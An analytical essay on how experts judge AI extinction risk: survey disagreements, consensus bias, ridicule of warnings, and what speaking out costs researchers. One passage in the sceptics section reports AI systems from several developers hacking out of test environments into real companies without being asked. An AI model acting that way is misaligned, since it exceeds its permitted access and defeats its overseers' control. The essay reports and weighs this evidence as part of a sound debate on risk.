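Writing a joint report can make the caution worse. The Scientific American article *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* gives an example. Most members of a panel think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. All of them accept 1 to 10 as possible, but only a few accept 100, so a panel that states only what all its members accept will report 1 to 10.

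Suppose the panel has ten members, and two of them see a 10 per cent chance that the answer is 100 while the other eight see none. If all ten opinions count equally, the chance of 100 is 2 per cent. A precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent, so the panel's combined opinion is a reason to act. The two dissenters may be wrong, but a minister who reads only the published range can't judge that, or even learn that they disagreed.

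When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, nearly all the experts agreed that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate as the climate warmed, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Some thought the danger was distant, others thought it might be closer, and some thought the data were too poor for any estimate. Satellites and field measurements had shown parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The panel projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat that these figures left out any future acceleration in ice flow. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres. Several scientists who worked on the report told Brysse and colleagues that the decision was the best they could make with the information they had, and it may have been. But people who see the figures without the caveats can easily assume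 that the omitted part is small, when the panel had said only that it couldn't estimate it.

An expert panel can report its judgments without requiring its members to agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts who took part in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, so these are not estimates of extinction.

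The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the experts' lists of their top three concerns. A report limited to the priorities they shared would have contained very little.

### How far the climate finding carries over to AI

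Scientists found the underestimates in climate science by measuring the rise in sea level. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk that way. Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, and some recent ones were much too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the problems.

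Some older forecasts were too early and others too late. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers have since moved 15 to a later date and three to an earlier one. Between 2022 and 2023, however, they moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier.

Underestimating progress is different from underestimating danger. Many AI researchers welcome fast progress, so a reluctance to predict it can't simply be a reluctance to alarm people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would raise forecasts of progress.

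The social pressures also differ. An IPCC author has to agree on a text with colleagues, while a researcher filling in a survey answers alone. Researchers' answers to surveys about AI are dramatic, as the next figures show. They may be more guarded in public, because speaking out can damage their careers. The climate record is a good reason to check whether an official assessment of AI has left out the most severe possibilities, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for extinction estimates.

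### Two surveys that seem to contradict each other

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. It included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control.

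AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, half the respondents put the probability at 5 per cent or more.

| | UCL | AI Impacts, 2023 edition | AI Impacts, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to July 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
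| Researchers invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| What they were asked for | Their one greatest worry | A probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The same probability |
| Result | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 51 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave it at least a 25 per cent chance.

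The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion has changed. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 per cent, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their minds. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, already gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean has risen only from about 16 to 18 per cent.

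The UCL figure of 3 per cent also depends on how the team categorised the answers. Of the 4,260 researchers, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were all separate categories. Merging these five would have given at most 12 per cent, more than any single category. But merging the four categories about how people use AI would have given nearly 25 per cent, so misuse of some kind would still have come first. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried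 about control or alignment.

Disagreement over whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is inevitable explains some of the variation. Someone who doesn't expect such machines has little reason to fear losing control of them. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that it is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype. Of those who did not, 1 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10 per cent about hype.

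### How one person can give both answers

A researcher who works on image recognition might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or something similar, perhaps in fifty years. She might also be almost certain that faked videos, which her own work makes easier to produce, will soon disrupt elections. She would then answer "fake videos" if UCL asked what worries her most, and "10 per cent" if AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction.

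The UCL question measures salience, or how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, while the AI Impacts question measures belief. A researcher could give existential risk a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. If every researcher were like her, UCL would report that existential risk was nobody's greatest worry, and AI Impacts would report that everyone gave it a 10 per cent chance. Another researcher could give extinction a 1 per cent chance but name it as his greatest worry because it would be so terrible.

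The AI Impacts surveys also found that researchers worry more about misinformation than about runaway AI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 edition, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

Still, the imagined researcher's answers are odd, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction, taken at face value, is an expected loss of some 800 million lives, far worse than a disrupted election. She may think that extinction is too distant or that nothing she does will affect it. Or she may mean only that she can't rule it out, and would never bet on that figure. A sceptic can fairly ask why so few researchers name extinction first if so many really believe it has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who takes the warnings seriously can answer that people often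 worry least about dangers they can't picture.

Researchers who see a serious risk don't necessarily want AI development to stop. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent of respondents said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Many researchers are also both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that machines better than people at every task would more likely turn out well than badly, but almost half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

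All of this predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, and the only later evidence is thin. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

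### The dispute over wording and samples

The UCL team objects to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction at all. In its view, the practice treats them as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and gives them no chance to say they would describe the risks differently.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected similar complaints about the 2023 edition. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some told respondents to assume that someone will build machines better than people at every task. Several questions do, but the one about extinction refers only to "future AI advances". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it, because it asked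 about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

Grace's defence, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that the survey put the extinction question in three different ways and asked everyone a further question about "extremely bad outcomes", and every version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent. This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't matter much. It doesn't answer the UCL team's objection that many researchers wouldn't have raised the subject themselves, because all four versions mention extinction and ask for a number.

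There is also some evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace finds the result surprising and knows of no replication. She adds that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would probably type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction rather than other disasters. Headlines about a "5 per cent chance of extinction" are therefore more specific than the survey question.

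Grace in turn criticizes the UCL sample. She puts its response rate at 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for her own 2023 survey, and says the UCL team reported no effort to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. UCL gives a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Grace also complained that the choice of researchers was not transparent and that the team had dropped a fifth of the completed surveys. The 2026 paper largely answers these two complaints. The team picked authors at random from a list of 165,226 and kept only those who had ticked a consent box.

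A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and with rates this low they might. In 2023 about 15 per cent of the invited researchers answered, and half of them put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. The share among all those invited could be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, to 92.5 per cent, if they would all have said at least 5 per cent. Groups whose members choose to take part can have very different views from others. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 per cent on a similar question, about three times the researchers' average.

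Grace has reasonable grounds to think her sample is far less skewed. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people left in protest over the word "extinction". Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent. UCL has no comparable checks, though it had less need to hide its subject because its question did not suggest an answer.

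### Closeness to the technology

Some of the disagreement may depend on how close people are to the work, or how well they know the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field's small 2025 survey asked AI experts how familiar they were with basic AI safety concepts, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might be less familiar because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to study it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

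The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a different pattern after studying people who worked on nuclear missile guidance. The people who produce the knowledge about a technology have many doubts, because they know how messy the tests were. People one step away, such as managers who rely on the results and are committed to the project, have the fewest doubts. Doubt rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology or prefer a rival. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of doubt against distance from the research dips in the middle.

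O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey fits this idea, because researchers' concerns were more varied than the confident promises and threats of public debate. But varied concerns don't show that individual researchers were unsure. Each could have been certain of a different danger, and the survey didn't ask how sure they were.

The trough can also apply to both sides of the argument about extinction. A company director who promises that AI will be safe and a campaigner who is sure that it will kill everyone may both be one step away from the experiments. To test the idea on AI, researchers would have to question the people who build the most advanced systems. Over three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, because it draws its names from journals and conferences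 where those companies publish less and less.

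## How ridicule works and who has used it

Researchers who doubt that AI could cause human extinction can criticise the survey questions, argue that such machines are a long way off, or just laugh. In *Is It You or Is It Me?*, Janes and Olson quote a dictionary that defines ridicule as "making someone the object of scornful laughter". But people can laugh at a warning and still have good reasons to reject it, so it is more useful to define ridicule narrowly, as dismissal that lowers a speaker's standing without answering the claim.

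A rude remark is still a rebuttal if, without its jokes and insults, it gives a reason that bears on whether the claim is true, even a bad reason. If it says only that the person making the claim is silly, it is ridicule. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, by the science writer Ball (2026), is a rebuttal despite its title. Ball argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable, which matters when a warning depends on the public trusting insiders.

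A flat denial can also dismiss a claim without answering or ridiculing it. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) reports that Huang, who runs the largest maker of AI chips, called predictions of extinction by 2030 exaggerated and irresponsible. This is scolding rather than ridicule, because people rarely scold someone they don't take seriously.

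Ridicule could weaken a warning in three ways. It could silence the person giving it or make others take them less seriously. It could teach onlookers what is unsafe to say, even if they haven't been ridiculed themselves. And it could make the audience less likely to believe the warning itself.

Janes and Olson suggest that targets find a joke harder to answer than an insult because anyone who objects seems to have no sense of humour. But jokes don't always lower their target's standing. In earlier experiments that Janes and Olson describe, hearing disparaging jokes about lawyers or men did not change people's attitudes to those groups. In another experiment, people who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, a group that some Canadians stereotype, expressed more negative stereotypes about them afterwards. Joking about a colleague's warning may therefore change the joker's attitudes more than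 the listeners', at least when the target has as much status as a lawyer or a scientist.

### Experiments on ridicule

"Jeer Pressure", first published in 2000, reports two experiments by Janes and Olson on people who see others being ridiculed. In one, each participant watched one of three eight-minute videos in which a stand-up comedian made jokes about another person, made the same jokes about himself, or told jokes with no target. Participants then rated four cartoons on a sheet that already showed ratings supposedly from previous participants. The experimenters had made up these ratings and scored the funniest cartoons lowest, so anyone who agreed with them was probably conforming. Participants also threw rope rings at a peg from a distance they chose. People who fear failure tend to stand either very close, where they can hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for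 missing.

Participants who had watched the comedian mock someone else conformed more and showed more fear of failure than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The result was the same when the video was a lesson in changing a bicycle tyre and an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes. In that experiment, participants also had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those who had seen the mockery recognised words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" faster, which suggests that they were thinking about rejection. This faster recognition statistically explained their fear of failure, but not their conformity. Janes and Olson think these participants may have conformed to avoid standing out.

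Watching ridicule did not make people less creative in either experiment, or in a third that measured only creativity. If this holds more widely, ridicule affects what onlookers are willing to say more than what they can think of.

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of ridicule on belief. In late 2014 the researchers recruited 813 Hungarians from an internet panel and played them a four-and-a-half-minute recording claiming that Jews, bankers and the European Union were secretly plotting against Hungary. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements about the plot, for a combined score from 8 to 88. They then heard one of four further recordings, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The researchers analysed the answers of the 709 people who listened to the end.

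| Second recording | Listeners | Fall in belief | Difference from the weather group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational counter-arguments | 172 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Ridicule of believers | 178 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Empathy with the accused groups | 186 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A weather forecast | 173 | None | – |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers were spread. A fall of 0.11 is about three points on the 80-point scale, so ridicule had a small effect, about as large as that of argument. The difference between ridicule and the weather forecast just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the effect of ridicule may also have come from argument, because the recording attacked the same logical flaws as the rational one while making fun of people who believe in lizard men.

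*‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study based on the accounts of former conspiracy theorists, instead concludes that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. Both findings could be right, since a joke that slightly changes an average listener's view might strengthen a committed believer's.

None of these researchers tested what ridicule does to scientists. Janes and Olson's participants watched strangers on a recording and had nothing at stake. Janes and Olson argue that ridicule in real life should have a stronger effect, since even this harmless kind had one. But a scientist who hears a colleague mocked also has data and allies, and can gain some professional credit by being right when others are wrong. Orosz and colleagues measured what lay people thought of a false conspiracy theory minutes after hearing it. Their results don't show whether a joke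 would make a minister doubt an expert's warning, or for how long.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

In the 1980s and 1990s, astronomers who warned that an asteroid or comet could devastate the earth often got a reaction they called the "giggle factor". The danger sounded like the plot of a film, and there was no historical record of an asteroid destroying a city. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1981, but the organisers never published its report.

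In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed within 700,000 kilometres of the earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. The next year the US House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find such objects faster. A group led by the astronomer David Morrison replied in 1992 with *The Spaceguard Survey*. The report estimated that about 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, large enough to ruin harvests around the world, crossed the earth's orbit, and that astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of them. Six new telescopes could find most of the rest in 25 years, and would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

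In January 1994 Morrison and Clark Chapman published an estimate of the risk in *Nature*. If an impact that kills a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years, a person's chance of dying in one is 1 in 2 million each year, or about 1 in 30,000 over a 65-year lifetime. Chapman and Morrison included other sizes of impact and got about 1 in 20,000, roughly an American's chance of dying in a plane crash. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000. Officials could compare even the lowest estimate with risks they already spent money on.

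That July, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collisions a year in advance, and people around the world saw pictures of dark scars about as large as the earth. The same week, a House committee voted to have NASA plan how to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids wider than one kilometre that cross the earth's orbit.

The comet made the danger visible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the House had made its first request four years earlier. The ridicule also did not give way to funding at once. NASA formally adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of these asteroids only in 1998. That March, astronomers had announced that a large asteroid might pass very close to the earth in 2028, and had withdrawn the warning a day later after finding the asteroid in old photographs. The false alarm did not stop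 the programme, and in 2005 Congress passed a law extending the search to objects 140 metres wide.

By 2011 NASA estimated that astronomers had found more than 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. None of those they had found was going to hit the earth in the next century. The astronomers' warning had been sound when they gave it, because nobody then knew where most of these asteroids were, and the search removed most of the risk by locating them.

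People who warn about AI can copy only part of this. Astronomers could estimate how often impacts happen by counting craters on the moon, but there is no such record for superhuman machines. Building telescopes also cost little and threatened nobody's business.

### Who has laughed at AI warnings

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He used the joke to argue that overpopulation might be a serious problem on Mars hundreds of years from now, but that nobody could do anything productive about it yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports that he has also argued that the future is too uncertain for anyone to consider such dangers usefully. The paper quotes a reply that nobody is moving billions of people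 to Mars, whereas companies already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. A better comparison, on this view, would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Ng's remark is therefore a rebuttal under the test above, although people who heard only the punchline got little more than the joke.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines. Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, conceded that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not Luddites, but argued that warnings like theirs would turn people against a technology that raises productivity and wages. That argument is a reason not to give the warning in public, but it has no bearing on whether the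 warning is true, so the award itself was ridicule. Atkinson answered the claim in a paper later that year, mostly by arguing that machines with general intelligence were still far off.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has been the most prominent scientist to use such language. In 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). He nearly always gives reasons too. TechSpot reports that he told the BBC he had no doubt computers would become more intelligent than people, but that this could take years or even decades. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligent machines need not have one. This is a strong reply to anyone who imagines machines that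 hate us or want power for its own sake, but a weaker one to Norbert Wiener's bottle factory example, in which the machine ruins its owner by doing what he asked.

In March 2023 a reporter at a White House briefing asked about an AI safety researcher's claim that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, laughed, then said the government was working on AI's risks but did not discuss extinction. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) began with her laughter, replied that the worry was not crazy, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. If Jean-Pierre was laughing at the claim, this is the purest case of ridicule in this list, but she may have been laughing at the reporter, since she also remarked on his delivery.

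In September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030, the BBC asked current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about such warnings. Some replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, said people joked partly because the idea was old and nobody in the industry had just discovered it.

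Others gave the BBC reasons for their doubts. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fears were exaggerated because he had offered so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This counts against claims that extinction is certain, but many people who give these warnings say only that it is possible. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade.

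### Whether the laughter had any effect

No study has measured how any of these episodes affected AI researchers, the public or officials, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Two months after the White House briefing, hundreds of experts and company leaders signed the statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers also kept reporting the concern in AI Impacts' surveys, so years of jokes had not stopped them from expressing it when asked in private.

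Ridicule did not stop Coxon's warning from reaching people either. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one of his posts received 24.1 million views within about two days. The view count doesn't measure how many people took the warning seriously, and some may have read the post to laugh at it.

The experiments give more reason to look for ridicule's effect on onlookers, who may have kept quiet. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quotes Coxon as claiming that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, fear of ridicule could be one reason, but they could also be worried about investors, lawyers or their jobs, or be less certain than he thought.

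### The sceptics' reply

Many sceptics would say that vague claims deserve to be laughed at. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a British group that campaigns against AI companies, asks how AI would wipe out humanity and finds that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. He mocks the people who then offered chances of 10, 20 or 30 per cent ("We all love a nice round number"). The complaint behind the mockery is fair. If someone gives extinction a 10 per cent chance within ten years and everyone is still alive in 2036, the forecast could still have been reasonable, and hardly any observation before then would prove it wrong.

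Ridicule also saves time. Nobody can write a careful reply to every prediction of the end of the world, and so far all of them have been wrong. But people who reject whatever sounds absurd will reject some real risks, such as asteroid impacts, which once sounded absurd.

One answer to the charge of vagueness is that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. However, the analogy assumes that people and machines will be opponents, which is part of what sceptics dispute. Another answer is to point to smaller events that people can check. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, noted that AI systems from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. These incidents show that developers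 can lose control of their systems in a limited way, but not that such failures will grow until they threaten everyone.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that an AI apocalypse would need a long chain of events, and that a failure at any link would prevent it. If a scenario has seven steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven happening is about 21 per cent. But his argument applies to one scenario at a time. If disaster could come by several routes, a break in one chain would leave the others intact. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply instead that AI already does harm, which is true but has little to do with extinction.

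In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing defences against superhuman AI to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". The joke was specifically about timing, and Littman also said that raising awareness was fine. His objection was much stronger then than in 2026, when researchers can test safety measures on systems that already write software and run experiments.

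Many of the jokes about extinction probably express what the jokers really think, rather than hiding a private fear. The University College London survey by Karanam and colleagues found that few AI researchers named extinction as their greatest worry.

### The part played by science fiction

Science fiction makes AI warnings easy to ridicule because it gives everyone a picture of the danger. DuPont's chairman had used the phrase "science fiction" against the ozone theory, though few people knew of any such story, whereas nearly everyone knows one about AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of dismissive phrases about AI warnings, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "nerd Apocalypse" and "Frankenstein complex". He also quotes a panel set up in 2009 by the main American association of AI researchers. Its members were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by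 futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel did discuss the idea of an intelligence explosion, but anyone who read only that phrase might not guess that the idea came from a scholarly paper by I. J. Good.

The *Terminator* picture also lets critics refute a claim that the speaker never made. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes fun of politicians "waking up in a sweat" over half-remembered films. It then argues that today's AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind, and that the danger lies in people who use it to design weapons. The objection is reasoned, and the article is generous to Coxon in granting that extreme worries are no sign of being wrong. But it responds to the plot of the film, in which the machines turn on their makers. A program can do great damage without a mind, as computer viruses do.

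An association with science fiction doesn't always discredit a warning. Astronomers who warned about asteroid impacts took the name "Spaceguard" from a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, and Congress later supported their search for asteroids.

### Mockery of the sceptics

People who believe the warnings have also used scorn. Yampolskiy describes sceptics as "very smart, ethical human beings", but he sorts them into types such as "non-experts", "wrong experts" and "ignorant of literature". He calls those who reject every concern "AI risk deniers" and compares them with people who deny climate change. He also compares the AI industry's reassurances with those of tobacco companies. Much like "Luddite", "denier" groups a person with people the audience already considers foolish or dishonest.

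Yampolskiy answers the sceptics' arguments one by one, so his paper as a whole passes the test, but his comparison with climate change assumes what he has to prove. Climate scientists have temperature records, while the consensus he accuses sceptics of denying is that of "the AI Safety community", most of whose members joined because they were already worried. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and classify sceptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that all of them are wrong.

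If watching ridicule makes people conform, it should do so whichever side does the ridiculing. A worried engineer might keep quiet at a company where everyone jokes about the apocalypse. An employee of an AI safety organisation who thinks the danger is exaggerated might also keep quiet after hearing colleagues call people with that view deniers.

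## What speaking out costs a researcher, and why concern stays private

An engineer who keeps quiet about AI risk may fear that colleagues will laugh at her, but she may also have a salary, shares and a research budget to lose. She would bear those losses alone, even if nobody listened to her warning. If the warning made the technology safer, everyone would benefit, including the colleagues who said nothing.

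Suppose that speaking out would cost a researcher $2 million, that it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing an important decision, and that the better decision would be worth $100 billion to the world. The expected benefit is $100 million, fifty times the cost. But her equal share of it, as one of about eight billion people, is just over one cent. If she considered only her own finances, she would stay silent, even though the expected benefit to the world would far exceed the cost of paying her to speak.

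Many people speak out anyway, from a sense of duty or because they expect some reward. Still, the first to speak may often be those with the least to lose, such as retired professors and founders who are already rich. They may not know the most about the newest systems.

### Credibility with the public

Many scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they go beyond describing a danger and say what people should do about it. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* In summer 2014, they asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, "Dr. Dave Wilson", and one of his Facebook posts, as a team member recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The post had six versions, which Eos' *Scientist Credibility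 Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes as six levels of advocacy. The mildest only reported a finding, while others urged people to act or supported a particular policy.

ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six versions of the post harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues. The version calling for more nuclear power plants lowered Wilson's own credibility. The version calling for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants did not, so asking for a specific policy can't fully explain the drop. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or not expected a climate scientist to promote it.

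The experiment was a mild test because Wilson was a stranger who posted only once and nobody attacked him. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked. Other researchers have since shown made-up profiles of academics with different political leanings to 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible, and the more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less participants trusted the research or wanted to read it. Those with opposing politics reacted most negatively. Together, the experiments suggest that scientists can urge action without losing much credibility, as long as their audience doesn't see the message as partisan.

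Both experiments measured how audiences reacted. A researcher's career depends much more on managers, funders and the colleagues who review her papers, and they may have their own reasons to dislike a warning.

### Early warners in other fields

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume includes a chapter by the philosopher Carl Cranor on how to protect people who give early warnings. In it, David Gee lists scientists who suffered harassment after publishing such warnings, including John Snow, who worked on cholera, Irving Selikoff, who studied asbestos, and Clair Patterson and Herbert Needleman, who both studied lead. Gee distinguishes harassment from scientific criticism, which any author should expect. Harassment includes personal attacks, obstacles to publication, lost funding or staff, missed promotions, accusations of misconduct and threats of legal action. Cranor adds that there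 is some evidence that young scientists avoid controversial fields for fear of such treatment.

Patterson lost research contracts after he challenged the lead industry in the 1960s. Needleman had linked lead in children's baby teeth to lower intelligence. In 1991, two psychologists who had worked as experts for the lead industry accused him of scientific misconduct, and he spent years clearing his name.

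The agency's histories mostly cover warnings that proved right, so the list shows that retaliation happens, but not how often, or whether it happens more to scientists who are right. Gee observes that people recognise harassment more readily once later science has supported the warning.

Gee wants professional associations to defend people who give early warnings in good faith, on evidence they reasonably believe, even if they turn out to be wrong. He accepts that this will produce some false alarms. He also wants a European award for harassed scientists, named after Henrik Ibsen, whose play *An Enemy of the People* is about a doctor whose town turns on him for reporting contaminated water. The judges should not include anyone whose own work the warning challenges. That condition would be hard to meet in AI, where many of the best-qualified judges work for the companies concerned or hold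 shares in them.

### Departures from Google and OpenAI

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues about the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The dangers it covered included the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Google also objected to an email in which she had criticised its record on diversity.

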